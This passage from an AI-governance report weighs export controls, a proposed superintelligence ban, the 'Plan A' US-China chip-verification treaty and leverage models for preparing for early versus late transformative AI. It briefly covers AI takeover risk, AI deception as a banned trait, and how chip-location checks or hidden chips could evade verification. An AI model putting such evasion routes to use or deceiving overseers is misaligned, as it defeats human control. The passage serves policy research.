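Supporters of the chip controls reply that China would be building its own industry anyway. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014 and in 2015 announced ambitious targets for making its own chips, years before the controls. A reader commenting at Asterisk likewise argues that China is already trying as hard as it can, and that experts still think it is years from catching up. China's behaviour in 2025 gives this some support, since officials discouraged companies from buying a weaker Nvidia chip after Washington allowed sales of it to resume.

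Suppose, to use invented dates, that the controls halve Chinese companies' computing until China can make enough chips of its own, but bring that date forward from 2040 to 2035. The controls would hold China back if transformative AI arrived in 2030 and help it if transformative AI arrived in 2037. By 2048 China would have enough chips of its own either way, so the controls would have made little difference to its computing. The lasting harm would be that the United States lost its leverage over China's supply five years sooner. If the reply is right, though, the controls don't bring self-sufficiency forward at all.

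Export controls on chip-making machines should hold their value longer than controls on the chips. A ban on selling chips to China creates customers for Chinese chip factories, while a ban on selling the machines makes those factories harder to build. Both are executive rules, though, and presidents have changed the chip rules several times since 2022, so neither can be relied on to last 20 years.

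### When the law is what causes the delay

With most causes of delay, a law only has to be in force and still work when transformative AI arrives. In a deliberate slowdown, the law has to hold throughout, because the delay ends if it fails. If the chance of collapse is 5% each year, a slowdown has about a 36% chance of lasting 20 years, and if it is 10%, about a 12% chance.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent American ban on artificial superintelligence in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would outlaw AI that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up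 to 20 years. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass Congress.

The ban refers to what a system can do, so efficiency gains would not make it outdated as they would a computing threshold. It also covers "precursor" traits, which according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) include the ability to deceive people, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The law would still apply to a system built on a new paradigm if it had any of these abilities.

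Such broad wording also causes problems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors describe current models as able to automate research on smarter AI, so the bill would outlaw systems that companies already have. Some supporters may want that, but officials would still have to decide what "greatly accelerate" means, and over 20 years an administration friendly to AI companies could interpret it so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing. Officials would also struggle to tell whether a system has a banned trait until somebody has trained and tested it, and the tests constantly need replacing.

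Developers would have to submit plans to the new department before starting work, Roll Call reports. But the sponsors' summary describes no way to find a company that never submitted a plan, or to check what another country is doing. The bill would make international agreements a goal of American policy. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without such an agreement. He said in November that a narrower "skinny bill" against AI that improves itself might attract Republican support, according to Reason. A narrower bill might last longer if both parties voted for it, but it would also need a way to find unreported work and check on other countries.

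### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* puts an agreement with China first. The scenario, a recommendation rather than a forecast, has the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, explains that the deal has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat as much as it can.

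The two countries first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is fairly easy while only a few companies can design or make them. They then search for existing chips using sales records and the visibility of large data centres, and expect to find 98.5% of them. All these chips go to licensed data centres, and each country's inspectors can install and check monitoring equipment in the other's centres. Companies may train more capable models, up to a limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s the countries stop raising it at about the level of the most brilliant humans, and spend years using systems of that level, under heavy guard, to work on alignment.

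To check what chips are doing, manufacturers can build security features into them, inspectors can attach separate monitoring devices, and governments can interview staff or reward whistleblowers. A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a message from a computer at a known location and signing the reply with a secret key. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond and has to travel both ways, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. But someone who extracted the key could fake the reply from a different machine. Engineers have yet to build many of these devices, and nobody has tested them against a government determined to cheat.

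Cost is less of an obstacle. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the first round of equipment at under $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre.

Politics could stop the plan much sooner. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that an alarmed president can't simply bind the United States for a decade. Private companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money, courts hear property claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. These obstacles could help later, because the next president would find it harder to abandon a Senate-approved treaty with a permanent inspectorate than a private understanding between leaders. But they make it much less likely that the agreement starts before somebody builds the system it is meant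 to prevent.

### How efficiency strains a cap

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), relies more directly on a computing threshold. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and verify compliance by tracking chips and checking their use. If training a model with some ability took 10^26 operations in 2026 and the requirement halved every year, companies could train one under the cap in less than seven years.

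The treaty's members could lower the cap to keep up with efficiency gains. If they halved it every year, after 20 years it would be about 10^18 operations, which one H100 could do in under an hour. Verifying compliance would then require monitoring nearly every fast computer in the world. The draft therefore also bans research that makes AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify. That would slow the efficiency gains, particularly if they depend on large experiments, but a government can count chips far more easily than it can monitor theoretical research.

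Hidden chips become more dangerous in the same way. By Plan A's estimate, about 1.5% of a country's chips would escape detection. If efficiency doubled every year, those chips could do after six years what the country's whole stock could do at the start. If 9% of them also broke each year, the fault rate implied by Meta's training run, it would take seven years. The AI Futures Project thinks a covert project would need more than a decade to produce an AI that gave its owner a decisive advantage. But *Additional research for Plan A* says the team disagreed about covert projects and remains very uncertain. The plan also makes AI research public so that each side can check the other's, which would let a hidden project copy every new method.

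Astral Codex Ten accepts that the agreement will weaken over time, and argues that the two countries must therefore get what they need from it within a decade or two. Its author thinks that stopping technical progress altogether might require authoritarian measures. Plan A's delay is about ten years, half of what this report defines as a late arrival. So even people who designed a detailed slowdown don't expect to hold one safely for much longer than 20 years.

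### Why nuclear safeguards have lasted

Nuclear inspections have lasted longer than that. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, and its inspectors still count nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras. The treaty that requires most countries to accept these inspections came into force in 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade or so, but only nine have them in 2026.

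The system survived partly because governments repaired it. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites, and in 1997 the agency introduced a stronger agreement that gave inspectors access to more places. The system also failed to stop North Korea, which announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb three years later.

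Deals between a few rivals have lasted less well. The START treaty and its successor limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons for most of three decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the last treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme had been in effect for about two years when the United States left it. Plan A would start as this kind of deal, though it would later bring in other countries.

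Nuclear inspectors have an advantage that AI inspectors would lack, because physics sets the amount of material a bomb needs. The International Atomic Energy Agency still treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for one, much as it did in the 1970s, whereas the computing needed to reach a given AI capability falls as algorithms improve. The technology for enriching uranium did change. Centrifuges fit in much smaller buildings than the enrichment plants of the 1940s, which made secret programmes in countries such as Pakistan and Iran harder to find. That improvement badly strained the inspection system, and an AI treaty would have to cope with a similar one every few years.

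A long slowdown also needs a plan for what happens if it collapses. If the United States and China had spent 15 years accumulating chips and better methods, a broken treaty could lead to a faster race than the one it stopped. Under Plan A, each country would build data centres that its rival could disable, either through remote switches or because the centres were in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If either side left the treaty, both would lose their newest computers. Governments would find this extremely hard to accept, but it would leave them closer to where they started than a treaty that only required both sides to wait.

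## How to divide effort between an early and a late arrival

Laws, experienced people and invested money can last through a twenty-year delay, but access to AI companies mostly can't. Nobody knows whether the delay will happen, so knowing what would last isn't enough to decide how much effort to put into each. Someone who gives a late arrival a 40% chance shouldn't automatically put 40% of their effort into preparing for one, since an hour of work may do far more good in one scenario than in the other.

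Leverage is how much good a unit of effort does if AI arrives at a given time. Multiplying it by the probability of that arrival time gives the expected value of working on that scenario. If early arrival has a 25% chance and an hour of work would do three times as much good in that scenario as in the late one, early and late work are equally valuable, because 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney points out that people have paid far more attention to the probabilities than to the leverage.

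### Cotton-Barratt's two models

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared the value of a little extra work on making AI safe if it arrived within 20 years with the value of the same work for an arrival in the 50 years after that. He started from the fact that nobody knows how hard the problem is. It might take 100 researcher-years or 10,000. If each order of magnitude is about equally likely, every doubling of the total work adds the same amount to the chance of success. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so an extra researcher-year is worth ten times as much when the total is 100 as when it is 1,000.

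The chance that an extra unit of work solves the problem is therefore proportional to *n*/*r*. Here *r* is all the work the problem will receive before the deadline, and *n* is how relevant today's work is compared with work done just before the deadline. Multiplying by *p*, the probability of facing the problem, gives the value of the extra work. The comparison between early and late is then a product of three ratios:

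value(early) / value(late) = p(early)/p(late) × n(early)/n(late) × r(late)/r(early)

Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. The median guess for the first ratio was 0.22, so they thought early arrival less than a quarter as likely as late arrival. The second was 1.5, because people can see more clearly what an early arrival would require. The third was 10, because a late problem would get many more years of work, in a richer world. The product is 3.3, so by these guesses extra work for an early arrival is about three times as valuable as extra work for a late one, even though they considered early arrival much less likely.

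This model leaves out the people today's work brings into the field. Cotton-Barratt's second model goes to the other extreme and assumes that work on each problem grows exponentially, driven by the work already done. Raising the total so far by 1% then keeps it 1% higher permanently, which adds the same amount to the chance of success whenever the deadline comes. A unit of work is a larger percentage of a smaller total, so other things equal, it is worth more on the problem that has received less work. The median guess was that late arrival had received three times as much work as early arrival. The value of early work relative to late work is then 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes late work about 1.5 times as valuable.

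He expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. The first suits a fix for a particular system, and the second a training programme. He also concluded that work for a late arrival is useful mainly because it attracts more people and more work, and that people should design it to do so.

The guesses behind both results varied widely. Multiplying the lowest guesses for each ratio in the first model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. The assumption about doubling also matters. If the chance of success grew with the square root of total work, the third ratio would fall from 10 to 3.2, and early and late work would be about equally valuable.

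Forecasts have changed a lot since 2015. If early and late arrival are equally likely, the first model gives 1 × 1.5 × 10 = 15. The LEAP expert panel's forecasts imply roughly a 33% chance of AGI in the next 20 years and a 45% chance in the 50 years after that. With those odds, the model still gives about 11.

The factor of 15 shows how much the forecast matters if nothing else has changed. Early work may not be 15 times as valuable in 2026, because the other ratios have changed too. Few people were preparing for an early arrival in 2015, and now much of the field is. If a late arrival would receive only three times as much work in total, the 15 falls to 4.5. After a long funding collapse, a late arrival might receive even less work.

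The growth model could now favour late work more strongly than it did in 2015. If people have already done three times as much work for an early arrival as for a late one, and the two are equally likely, late work is three times as valuable as early work. The same forecast can therefore support opposite conclusions about a language-model experiment and a teaching programme.

### What is at stake in 2027, 2035 and 2045

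In a January 2026 note for Forethought, a research organisation, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor compared leverage in scenarios where AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For work planned for 2028, 2045 is slightly too early to count as a late arrival, but it is the closest of the three dates.

One way to do good is to prevent an AI takeover. The value of this work is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Another way is to improve the future if no takeover happens, for instance by making it harder for a few people to seize power with AI's help. The value of that work is the size of the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens.

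Preventing a takeover is therefore worth less in scenarios where the future would probably go badly anyway. MacAskill and Taylor each roughly estimated the chance of a future close to the best possible one, assuming that AI doesn't take over, by guessing four probabilities and multiplying them. The first is the probability that civilisation avoids extreme concentration of power, which they define as fewer than 20 people controlling nearly everything. The second is that it avoids other catastrophes, such as war and engineered pandemics. The third is that enough people with good values have influence, and the fourth is that these people avoid locking in mistaken values and manage to bargain with people who disagree.

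| AI research fully automatic by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.16 | 0.043 |

The note gives 0.14 for Taylor's 2045 figure, but her four probabilities multiply to 0.16. With that correction, she values a future without takeover about 75% more highly in 2035 than in 2045, rather than 93% more. For MacAskill, the difference is 58%.

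Both think 2027 is worse than 2035, mainly because a very fast transition could let a small group take power. They rate 2045 lower because China is more likely to be ahead by then, and they put the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China wins. MacAskill puts it at 10–20% if the United States wins. Readers who see less difference between the two countries will be less worried about a late arrival.

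On these numbers, someone trying to prevent a takeover should focus on a 2027 arrival if they could reduce the risk by about 30–50% more in that case than with a 2035 arrival. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet that test. They think funders should focus on an arrival nearer 2035, because finding good uses for large sums takes time and a slower transition might let them pay for AI researchers. People trying to make the future better if there is no takeover should tentatively focus on an arrival around 2045, since a takeover is probably less likely then. It is unclear whether they could achieve more in that case, because they would understand the problem better but probably have less influence over whoever was building the AI.

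MacAskill and Taylor don't trust their numbers much. They had expected a later arrival to look better, and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked 2027 first. They think the idea of counting the value of the future matters more than their estimates of it. That seems right, because their estimated values for the three dates differ by less than a factor of two, while the guesses for how much work each of Cotton-Barratt's problems would receive differed by a factor of about twenty.

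### The case for concentrating on an early arrival

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made the strongest reply in a comment on Toby Ord's essay "Broad Timelines". He agrees that people should spread their forecasts over many years, but thinks most of them should still work on early arrival. He argues that few people are preparing for it now compared with how many will prepare for a later one. If AI arrives early, today's companies, methods and politicians will probably still be there, which makes planning easier. He also thinks early scenarios are more dangerous and that people work better on problems that feel close.

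Greenblatt expects work for an early arrival to remain fairly useful if AI comes late, but he thinks work for a late arrival helps less if AI comes early. If so, a wrong guess about the date wastes less work when people have prepared for an early arrival.

For research, the evidence partly supports him. Circuit researchers moved from image models to language models, while logical induction, which applies to any kind of reasoner, has not visibly made current systems safer. But work on current models transfers much less well if the paradigm changes, as happened with Weld and Etzioni's planner. The claim is also weaker outside research, since an incident database or a good teacher is useful whether AI arrives early or late. One reader objected that work aimed at an early arrival can also do harm, because AI companies use the possibility that AI is close to justify racing to build it first.

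The counterargument Greenblatt finds most sympathetic is that much of the effort should go into improving futures in which AI doesn't take over, where a late arrival may offer more leverage. He doesn't currently agree with it but is very uncertain.

*Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) shows how much these arguments can change a decision, using the example of a master's degree in public policy. The student would study in 2027 and 2028, then be 40% more effective each year until 2036, after which the degree would make no difference. tlevin asks when people will make the decisions that matter most, rather than when AI arrives, and uses percentages that Greenblatt endorsed in conversation. The last column below multiplies each period's share of the decisions by a guess at leverage, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

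| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Without the leverage weights, taking the degree scores slightly higher, at 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, than going straight to work, at 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. With the weights, going straight to work scores higher, by 87 to 60.

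The result changes once leverage before 2029 exceeds 1.2 times leverage in the following years, and nobody can estimate leverage that accurately. tlevin took the threefold figure from answers to a different question in a 2024 survey, calls this repurposing crude, and accepts that the figure may be totally wrong. The example also leaves out most of the benefit of a degree if AI arrives late. If the 40% advantage lasted for the rest of the student's career, the degree would come out ahead by 119 to 100 without the weights, but would still lose with them.

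### Ord's answer

In his March 2026 essay "Broad Timelines", Ord agrees that governments should do more to prepare for an early arrival. But he thinks the people already working on AI safety are preparing for it heavily, and may be betting on an early arrival rather than just insuring against one. Under his forecast, which has a median of 2038, a five-year book project still keeps about 80% of its value. When he started *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's future, Ord feared AI might come too soon for it to matter. But the book came out in 2020, and he still meets people who entered the field because of it.

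Toby Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best about half the time once they allow for AI. People's best option is often several times better than their second best, so it can lose much of its value and still be the better choice. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), an interview recorded in July, he says a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value, which hardly matters if it would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative. He also warns against choosing a plan to avoid feeling like a "chump". A project may have been the right choice even if it becomes pointless after three years.

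The 80% figure accounts for probability but not for leverage. Suppose a quick project is worth 1 if AI arrives after five years, and *k* if it arrives sooner. A slow project is worth nothing if AI arrives within five years. If *p* is the chance of that, the slow project is the better choice only if its value in the later case is more than

(p × k + 1 − p) / (1 − p)

| Leverage of early work (*k*) | 20% chance of arrival within five years | 50% chance |
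|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 11 |

Under Ord's forecast, a book that would do twice as much good as a quick project is worth writing unless early work has very high leverage. Under Greenblatt's, which gives full automation of AI research about a 50% chance by March 2031, the book has to do about four times as much good as the quick project if early leverage is 3. Many projects would do between two and four times as much good as a quick one, so the disagreement affects what people should do. Under either forecast, an organisation that might grow a hundredfold is worth starting. *Enough about AI timelines* argues that a plan that depends on every small change in a forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing.

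### Work that cannot wait

A simple compromise is to start with the work meant for an early arrival and do the rest later. Only that work could help if AI comes early, and there will be time for the rest if it comes late. One reason to concentrate on early arrival, according to Delaney, is that it is easier to switch from a short-term plan to a long-term one than the reverse.

The rule works well for engineering. *You should delay engineering heavy research* compares AI research to space travel, where a probe launched towards Alpha Centauri in 2040 could overtake one launched in 2025 because its engines would be better. Similarly, a long training run started in 2022 would not have produced a better model than a much shorter one in 2024. A safety project that takes two years with the tools of 2026 might take two weeks in 2035, so it makes sense to wait if nobody needs the result before then.

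But some work takes a fixed number of years however good the tools become. Suppose an international inspection system needs 20 years of negotiation, trials and repair. Diplomats who start in 2026 will finish in 2046, but if they wait until 2032 to make sure AI isn't arriving early, they won't finish until 2052. If AI arrives between 2046 and 2052, the system won't be ready because they waited. Delaney makes an exception for such work, and gives community building as an example.

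A field that grows by 10% a year and starts six years late will be 44% smaller at every later date than if it had started on time, unless it grows faster to catch up. The accident records it would have collected in those six years will never exist.

The rule also needs someone to decide when "later" has begun. If the best forecast in 2026 is that transformative AI is three years away, and the best forecast in 2029 is the same, people following the rule will keep choosing three-year projects. After 20 years they will have done many short projects but never started the inspection system. *Views on when AGI comes* avoids this problem by proposing that some people work now on what would help if AGI came in 20 or 50 years, while others prepare for the next ten years. A sensible version of the rule would postpone only the late-arrival work that people could finish quickly once they started.

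### Delaney's other considerations

Some of Delaney's considerations depend on how dangerous AI is. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI comes early, with a 30% risk of catastrophe, and an 80% chance that it comes later, with a 5% risk. Early arrival then contributes 6 percentage points of risk and late arrival only 4, although late arrival is four times as likely. So people who think the overall danger is low may do best with what Delaney calls firefighting, which means working on the unusually early cases, where most of the danger is.

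People who think an early arrival would almost certainly end in disaster may often do more good by preparing for a late one, where success is at least possible. If an early arrival is almost hopeless, extra work on it barely changes the outcome, just as a funder at the bottom of Cook and Corlouer's S-shaped curve gets little for their money. So two people with the same forecast of when AI will arrive can reasonably prepare for different dates because one is more pessimistic about alignment.

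Delaney lists further reasons to prepare for a late arrival. Many people in the field are young and will have more influence in 20 years. A future American government may listen to them more than the present one does. The very best outcomes may also need long preparation. But an early arrival is easier to predict, and fewer people will have had the chance to work on it.

Delaney leans towards planning for the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. That date is about 2033 on Ord's forecast, about 2044 on the LEAP panel's, and before 2028 on the AI Futures Project's forecast for top-expert-dominating AI. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic. It is a useful reminder to plan for dates somewhat earlier than the median, but a community that put all its effort into 2033 would be badly prepared for both 2028 and 2050.

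Nobody has measured how the field divides its effort, so it's hard to say whether the split should change. Ord suspects the field does too little long-term work, while tlevin isn't sure the present balance is far off.

### A researcher, a funder and a student

People who agree on the forecast should still focus on different arrival dates. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours makes this point about careers in an interview with Qureshi (2026), contrasting a new graduate with a senior government official, who has far more influence now.

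Suppose an experienced researcher who studies current language models, a funder with $100 million, and a 20-year-old student all give transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving before 2032, 35% between 2032 and 2045, and 35% in 2046 or later. The leverage figures in the table are invented, but they follow the general pattern that Forethought and Delaney describe. They compare dates for the same person, so the researcher's 6 doesn't mean the researcher does more good than the funder. If each doubling of effort adds the same benefit, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, the best split is proportional to probability times leverage.

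| Person | Leverage: before 2032, 2032–2045, 2046 or later | Effort before 2032 | Effort for 2032–2045 | Effort for 2046 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 6, 2, 1 | 63% | 25% | 12% |
| Funder | 1, 2, 1 | 22% | 52% | 26% |
| Student | ¼, 1, 1 | 10% | 45% | 45% |

For the researcher, the products are 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, 0.35 × 2 = 0.7 and 0.35 × 1 = 0.35, which add up to 2.85. The first is 63% of the total, or about three days of a five-day week on the safety of current models. Another day or so could go to methods that other kinds of neural network could use. The remaining half-day would be enough to supervise a student and write down which ideas failed. One researcher is a tiny part of the field, so spending the whole week on current models would also be reasonable, as long as others cover the later dates.

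The funder would aim $22 million at an early arrival. Much of it should probably pay for staff, because Todd says METR has about 30 promising projects but can take on only one or two a quarter. The $52 million for the middle period could support new organisations and research programmes that need several years to start. Some of the last $26 million should pay for teachers and accident records now, because those cannot wait. The funder could invest the rest outside AI companies. *Crucial questions about optimal timing of work and donations* describes a donor who thinks leverage is falling but might still do better to invest for ten years. At a 5% return after inflation, the money would grow by 63%, so waiting is worthwhile only if leverage falls by less than 39% over those ten years.

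The student can do little before 2032 and would be about 45 if AI arrived in 2051. A degree in statistics or computer security would help in both later periods, so the student doesn't really have to choose between them. The 10% could go to a short AI safety course or a summer fellowship. Either would also show whether the student is unusually good at the work. If so, the leverage figure for early arrival would be too low.

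If all three doubled their estimate of the chance of arrival before 2032 to 60%, and gave 20% to each later period, the researcher would put 86% of their effort into early arrival, the funder 50% and the student 27%. The student would still put nearly three quarters of their effort into preparing for later dates.
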